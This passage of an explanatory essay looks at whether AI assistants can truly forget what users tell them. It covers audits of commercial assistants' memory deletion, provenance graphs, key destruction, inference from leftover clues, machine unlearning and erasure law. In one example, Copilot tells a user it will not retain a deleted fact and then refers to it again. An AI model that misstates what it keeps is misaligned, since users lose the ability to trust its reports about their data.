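|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages only | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| Key facts | 21% | 21% | 0% |
| One-sentence summaries | 19% | 19% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini produced similar results for original messages and key facts. The summaries usually left the codes out, but when a summary kept a code, deleting the original message didn't remove the code from the summary. Rewriting, removing or redacting the summaries worked equally well. The zeros cover only exact repetitions of a code, so a summary that turned "depression" into "a difficult winter" would have passed the test. Chen and colleagues also didn't test what remained in embeddings or caches.

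### The assistant's own replies

The transcript also contains the assistant's replies. If one of them began with "Since you're being treated for depression", deleting Ana's message would still leave the fact in that reply.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three products in which information remained after a user tried to remove it. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but after one user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, the remaining replies still revealed where the user lived. Copilot removed a sensitive fact from its saved memories and told the user that it would not retain it, but referred to it again because it was still in the chat history. When a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it brought the fact up in the next exchange. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

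Letting old messages drop out of the context window doesn't guarantee that the information in them is gone. Ohrimenko gave a model only the five most recent messages each time it replied. The user's first message, which named a city, was soon out of range, but the model still picked up the location from an earlier reply that had drawn on that message.

In a larger test, Ohrimenko asked two small OpenAI models with full conversation memory to forget one fact about each of 100 invented people. One model still answered 96% of questions about those facts correctly, and the other 98.5%. Typing "forget that I live in Paris" adds another message containing the fact. In a second dataset, one model answered questions about the forgotten facts more accurately after the requests than before.

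An agent in the middle of a task holds even more copies. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports that deleting the stored record made no difference to what leaked through a running agent's answers, summaries, plans and cached text. If Ana's assistant had already planned her week around her treatment, it would carry on with the plan even after the record was deleted.

### What five commercial assistants kept

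Jarin and colleagues, whose audit found that Gemini disclosed remembered facts in emails, also tested deletion. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika. They invented two people, each with 83 personal facts, such as a medical condition, an income or a visa status. In the ordinary version of the test, the facts came up while the invented user was getting help with everyday tasks, without any request to remember them.

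The researchers counted a fact as stored if the assistant listed it on its memory page or gave it in answer to a straightforward question after they had deleted the chats. They then deleted the memories too, waited 48 hours, and asked about each fact again. The last two columns show how often the answers revealed the right fact.

| Assistant | Facts stored, of 83 | Facts the user could see | Revealed after deleting chats | Revealed after deleting chats and memory |
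|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | about 26% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

(Replika's total and its "about 26%" come from the averages for all five assistants.)

Jarin and colleagues report a gap of about 20% between stored and visible facts. This means that asking about facts one by one revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the 83 facts than the memory pages showed. The table's figures add up to 203 stored facts, of which users could see 86, or about 42%. Claude's page was nearly complete, while Gemini and Copilot showed none of these facts.

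Deleting memory made almost no difference with Copilot and only a modest one with ChatGPT, but it worked almost completely with Claude and Gemini. The researchers conclude that all five assistants leaked after deletion, but this is true only when all their test conditions are combined, since Gemini revealed nothing when they asked directly after ordinary use. Claude revealed deleted information in 0.6% of its answers, or about three in 500. The researchers ran each test three times, so one lucky guess, repeated in each run, could account for this.

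Guessing could explain some of the audit's results, because the researchers don't describe a comparison account that had never received the facts. An assistant could guess someone's marital status, but it would be unlikely to guess ulcerative colitis or the approval of an H-1B visa, both of which ChatGPT revealed after deletion. The audit can't show where these facts remained, or whether they would have disappeared after more than 48 hours.

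To rule out guessing, Saleh and colleagues built pairs of agents and told only one agent in each pair a secret code. They let the system write a summary, then deleted the original message. A small Qwen model recovered the code in about two thirds of cases from the agents that had received it and in none from the others. In another test, the full code was gone, but its parts survived in separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed the code in 62% to 99% of cases.

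Their agents used an artificially simple memory, and the summary copied the original text word for word. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether mainstream memory systems forget information when users ask in ordinary language, using 50 sets of dialogues and 1,742 questions. None of the systems did so reliably. The benchmark also checks whether a system has deleted things the user wanted to keep, which becomes more likely as deletion becomes more thorough.

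### Tracing what came from what

A system can find the copies of a fact if it records what was in the model's context window each time the model wrote something. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, keeps this record as a graph. If message 1 was in the context window when the model wrote message 4, and message 4 was there when it wrote message 8, then deleting message 1 also deletes 4 and 8. With DeLLM, the two OpenAI models' accuracy on forgotten facts fell to 2.5%, close to their accuracy with no memory. They still answered nearly every question about the other facts correctly.

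Searching for and deleting text that resembles the unwanted fact worked much less well. To remove information as thoroughly as DeLLM, this method had to delete so much that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%.

Tracing also deletes too much, because it treats everything the model wrote with the fact in view as derived from it, whether or not the model used the fact. Ameur and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If users delete a random share p of their messages, and a derived memory depends on f original messages, its chance of surviving is about:

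(1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages leaves a memory based on 100 messages with a 37% chance of survival, since the chance that none of those 100 is deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In the largest test, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, so each memory depended on about 182 messages on average. Deleting 1% of the messages erased 73% of the derived memories and cut the system's score for answering questions by half, from 27.8 to 13.8.

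That would be a lot to lose for forgetting one remark, but Ameur and colleagues found two ways to reduce the loss. The system can rewrite the lost summaries from the remaining messages, which brought the score back to 27.9. It can also write memories from four messages at a time, so that each memory depends on very few messages. Deleting 1% of messages then erased only 3.8% of memories, and the system answered questions better even before any deletion. Developers who want their agents to be able to forget should therefore plan for deletion when they decide how the agent writes its memories.

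### Destroying the keys

A complete graph doesn't help a company overwrite every backup, so Ameur and colleagues encrypt each memory with a key that the system computes partly from the keys of the texts it came from. If the system destroys the key to Ana's message, it can no longer compute the keys to the summary, the profile or anything else derived from the message. Encrypted copies may remain on a backup, but nobody can read them.

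This method leaked none of the planted secrets when it counted everything the model had read as a source. When it counted only the three closest texts, it erased far fewer memories but left the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets exposed.

According to Ameur and colleagues, no storage scheme can remove what the model's weights already contain, what other messages repeat, or what someone copied out of the system before the request. In the longer trial of the scheme in mem0, forgetting the messages that contained secrets destroyed 127 of 130 memories, because mem0 shows its model the last ten messages.

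### When other remarks give it away

Even if Ana deleted her sentence and everything derived from it, the assistant would still have her remarks about a Tuesday appointment, a new prescription and the car park at a particular clinic. She wrote these remarks herself, so no graph of the assistant's writing would connect them to the deleted sentence. Ohrimenko gives the example of a user who deletes "I live in Paris" but has also mentioned running beside the Seine.

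Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MemCut*, tested this with 456 secrets hidden in conversations lasting one to three simulated months. Each secret was stated directly and also implied by several ordinary messages taken together. In one type of case, the clues form a chain. A contract leads to a company, a filing shows who owns it, and a dinner record reveals whom the owner married. The researchers deleted the direct statement and everything derived from it, then asked a multiple-choice question about the secret.

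Models given the surviving related messages worked out 85% to 99% of the secrets, depending on the model and the memory system. They did worse when the system had to find the messages itself. With a store that searched messages individually, they answered correctly for 57% to 60% of secrets, down from 91% to 95% before deletion. An assistant can therefore seem to have forgotten something because its search missed the clues, and it might find them if the question were worded differently.

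Zhang and colleagues then had a language model choose ten more messages to delete for each secret. Ten deletions could have removed every clue, but 39% to 76% of the secrets remained recoverable, partly because the search did not return some of the clues to the model.

These conversations were designed to be hard. Each secret could be derived from about 16 different combinations of messages, whereas most things people tell an assistant probably leave fewer clues. Ana also might not want the clues deleted. She may need the assistant to remember her Tuesday appointment even though she doesn't want it to conclude anything about her health.

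The assistant could instead keep a list of conclusions it must not draw, but then it would have to store what she asked it to forget. Saleh and colleagues partly avoid this by storing a coded fingerprint of the secret, which the system compares with anything it is about to save. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the secret, but it matches only the exact wording, so the system would miss a paraphrase. When the assistant could still infer something from clues, it seems better to restrict what it may do with the conclusion than to promise that it can no longer reach it.

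### Taking a fact out of the weights

None of these methods changes the model itself. If a company trained a model on Ana's chats, removing the chats' influence requires a process called machine unlearning. Exact methods retrain all or part of the model without the data, which takes a lot of computation. Approximate methods take less, because they adjust the model's weights using an estimate of what the data contributed, but Ohrimenko notes that people may still be able to extract the data afterwards. Jarin and colleagues quote the UK's data protection regulator, which accepts in draft guidance that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model".

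Doubts about unlearning go back at least to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a 2024 paper on generative AI policy. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which aims at exact deletion in models with billions of parameters, cites that paper and a later one on the "false sense of unlearning". Researchers have also questioned the tests used to evaluate unlearning, as in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025).

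Unlearning is harder in agents because a fact deleted from the model's weights can return from the agent's memory, and vice versa. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, call this backflow. A model that still contains a fact can repeat it in a conversation, and the system may then save it as a new memory. If the company removes the fact from the weights but misses a stored summary, retrieval brings it back. The paper's method clears the material from memory first, then trains the model to answer questions about it much as an untrained model would. Wang and colleagues report a 24.8% improvement in privacy with accuracy above 90%. But they tested the method on medical question-answering benchmarks, including one of entrance-exam questions, so the results are weak evidence that it can remove a personal remark.

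*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that an agent can also reacquire information after deletion, and includes a snapshot of the web in its tests. A September survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), found that work on coordinating deletion had succeeded in a controlled prototype but had not shown that information was completely removed, or that protection lasted when different parties own the agents. It is far easier for Ana to keep her chats out of training than to have them removed afterwards.

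### Erasure in law, and the chats OpenAI had to keep

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure. As *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, summarises it, people can ask a company to delete their data if they withdraw consent, if the company no longer needs the data, or if it processed the data unlawfully. A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable technical steps to tell others processing the data about the request.

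Withdrawing consent removes Ana's permission for future use of her data, but does not itself erase the data. If her assistant's memory never relied on consent, she has nothing to withdraw. She could still ask the company to erase a remark she made to get one answer, arguing that the company no longer needs it. Her brother could make a similar request about his debts, because the data is about him, but he would first have to find out that the assistant had stored it.

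The right ought to cover derived memories, since a summary of Ana's treatment is information about her, just as her message was. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to make this explicit by requiring "functional deletion", meaning a company must ensure that deleted information no longer appears in outputs or tool calls. Regulators could test this from outside, as the researchers did, but passing wouldn't prove that the data was gone, because a system can keep hidden copies, as mem0 did.

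A court can also stop a company from deleting data. On May 13, 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US magistrate judge ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Willison pointed out that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through OpenAI's programming interface, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

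The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records an agreement between OpenAI and the news publishers that ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on September 26, 2025. MLex reports two exceptions to the return to normal deletion. OpenAI would keep the data it had already preserved, unless it came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and would keep preserving outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on. OpenAI (2025) confirmed in October that it was still storing "limited historical" user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. An American who held a temporary chat in June 2025 therefore could not assume that it had been deleted.

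If consent were the only test, keeping these chats would be plainly wrong, because people had used the temporary setting expecting OpenAI to delete them. Contextual integrity allows information to pass when the law requires it, and it also considers that very few people could see the chats. But the order still deserves scrutiny at the second stage, because it affected a huge number of people who had no part in the copyright dispute, some of whom had probably used temporary chats to discuss things they would tell nobody else.

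### Where revocation works

How much control Ana has depends on where the fact has gone.

| Where the fact is | Can she take it back? | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory entries | Yes | A delete button that also clears hidden entries and history tables |
| Chat history | Yes | Deleting the replies as well as her message |
| Summaries, profiles and embeddings | Yes, if the system recorded their sources | Deleting or rewriting them |
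| Backups | Yes, if the company encrypted them suitably beforehand | Destroying the keys |
| Other remarks that imply the fact | Partly | Deleting things she may want to keep |
| Model weights | Not reliably without retraining | Keeping her chats out of training |
| Other people and companies | Only if they cooperate | Asking them to delete it, though they may already have acted on it |
| Past decisions | Sometimes | Someone willing to reverse them |

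Notice and consent relies on withdrawal more than its defenders usually admit, because a quick click is easier to accept as permission if the person can change their mind later. A well-designed system could honour a withdrawal for memory that the company controls, although the audits show that several products don't yet do so. Ana also can't withdraw a fact she doesn't know the assistant has, so hidden memories weaken her consent even if the delete button works.

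Consent to use information in training or in messages to other people is close to permanent. A company should ask for it separately and explain that deleting the memory later won't undo either use. A general notice that "you can delete your data at any time" would mislead Ana about the message to her manager.

Contextual integrity depends less on withdrawal than consent does, because an evaluator can use it to object to a flow before anyone regrets it. But it has a similar problem with time. The condition on Ana's original remark, that her assistant would use it to answer her question, means little if copies remain available for years of unrelated tasks. An evaluator can include a time limit in the transmission principle, but someone still has to enforce it.

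The same tools could delete information without waiting for a request. The system could attach an expiry date to a fact, apply the same date to everything derived from it, and destroy the keys on that date. A remark made to get one answer might expire after a few weeks unless Ana chose to keep it. This would also protect her brother, who has no account and can't delete anything himself, and it would leave less data for a court to preserve or a thief to steal. The theory doesn't specify the number of weeks, though, and people have had little time to settle on one for assistants.
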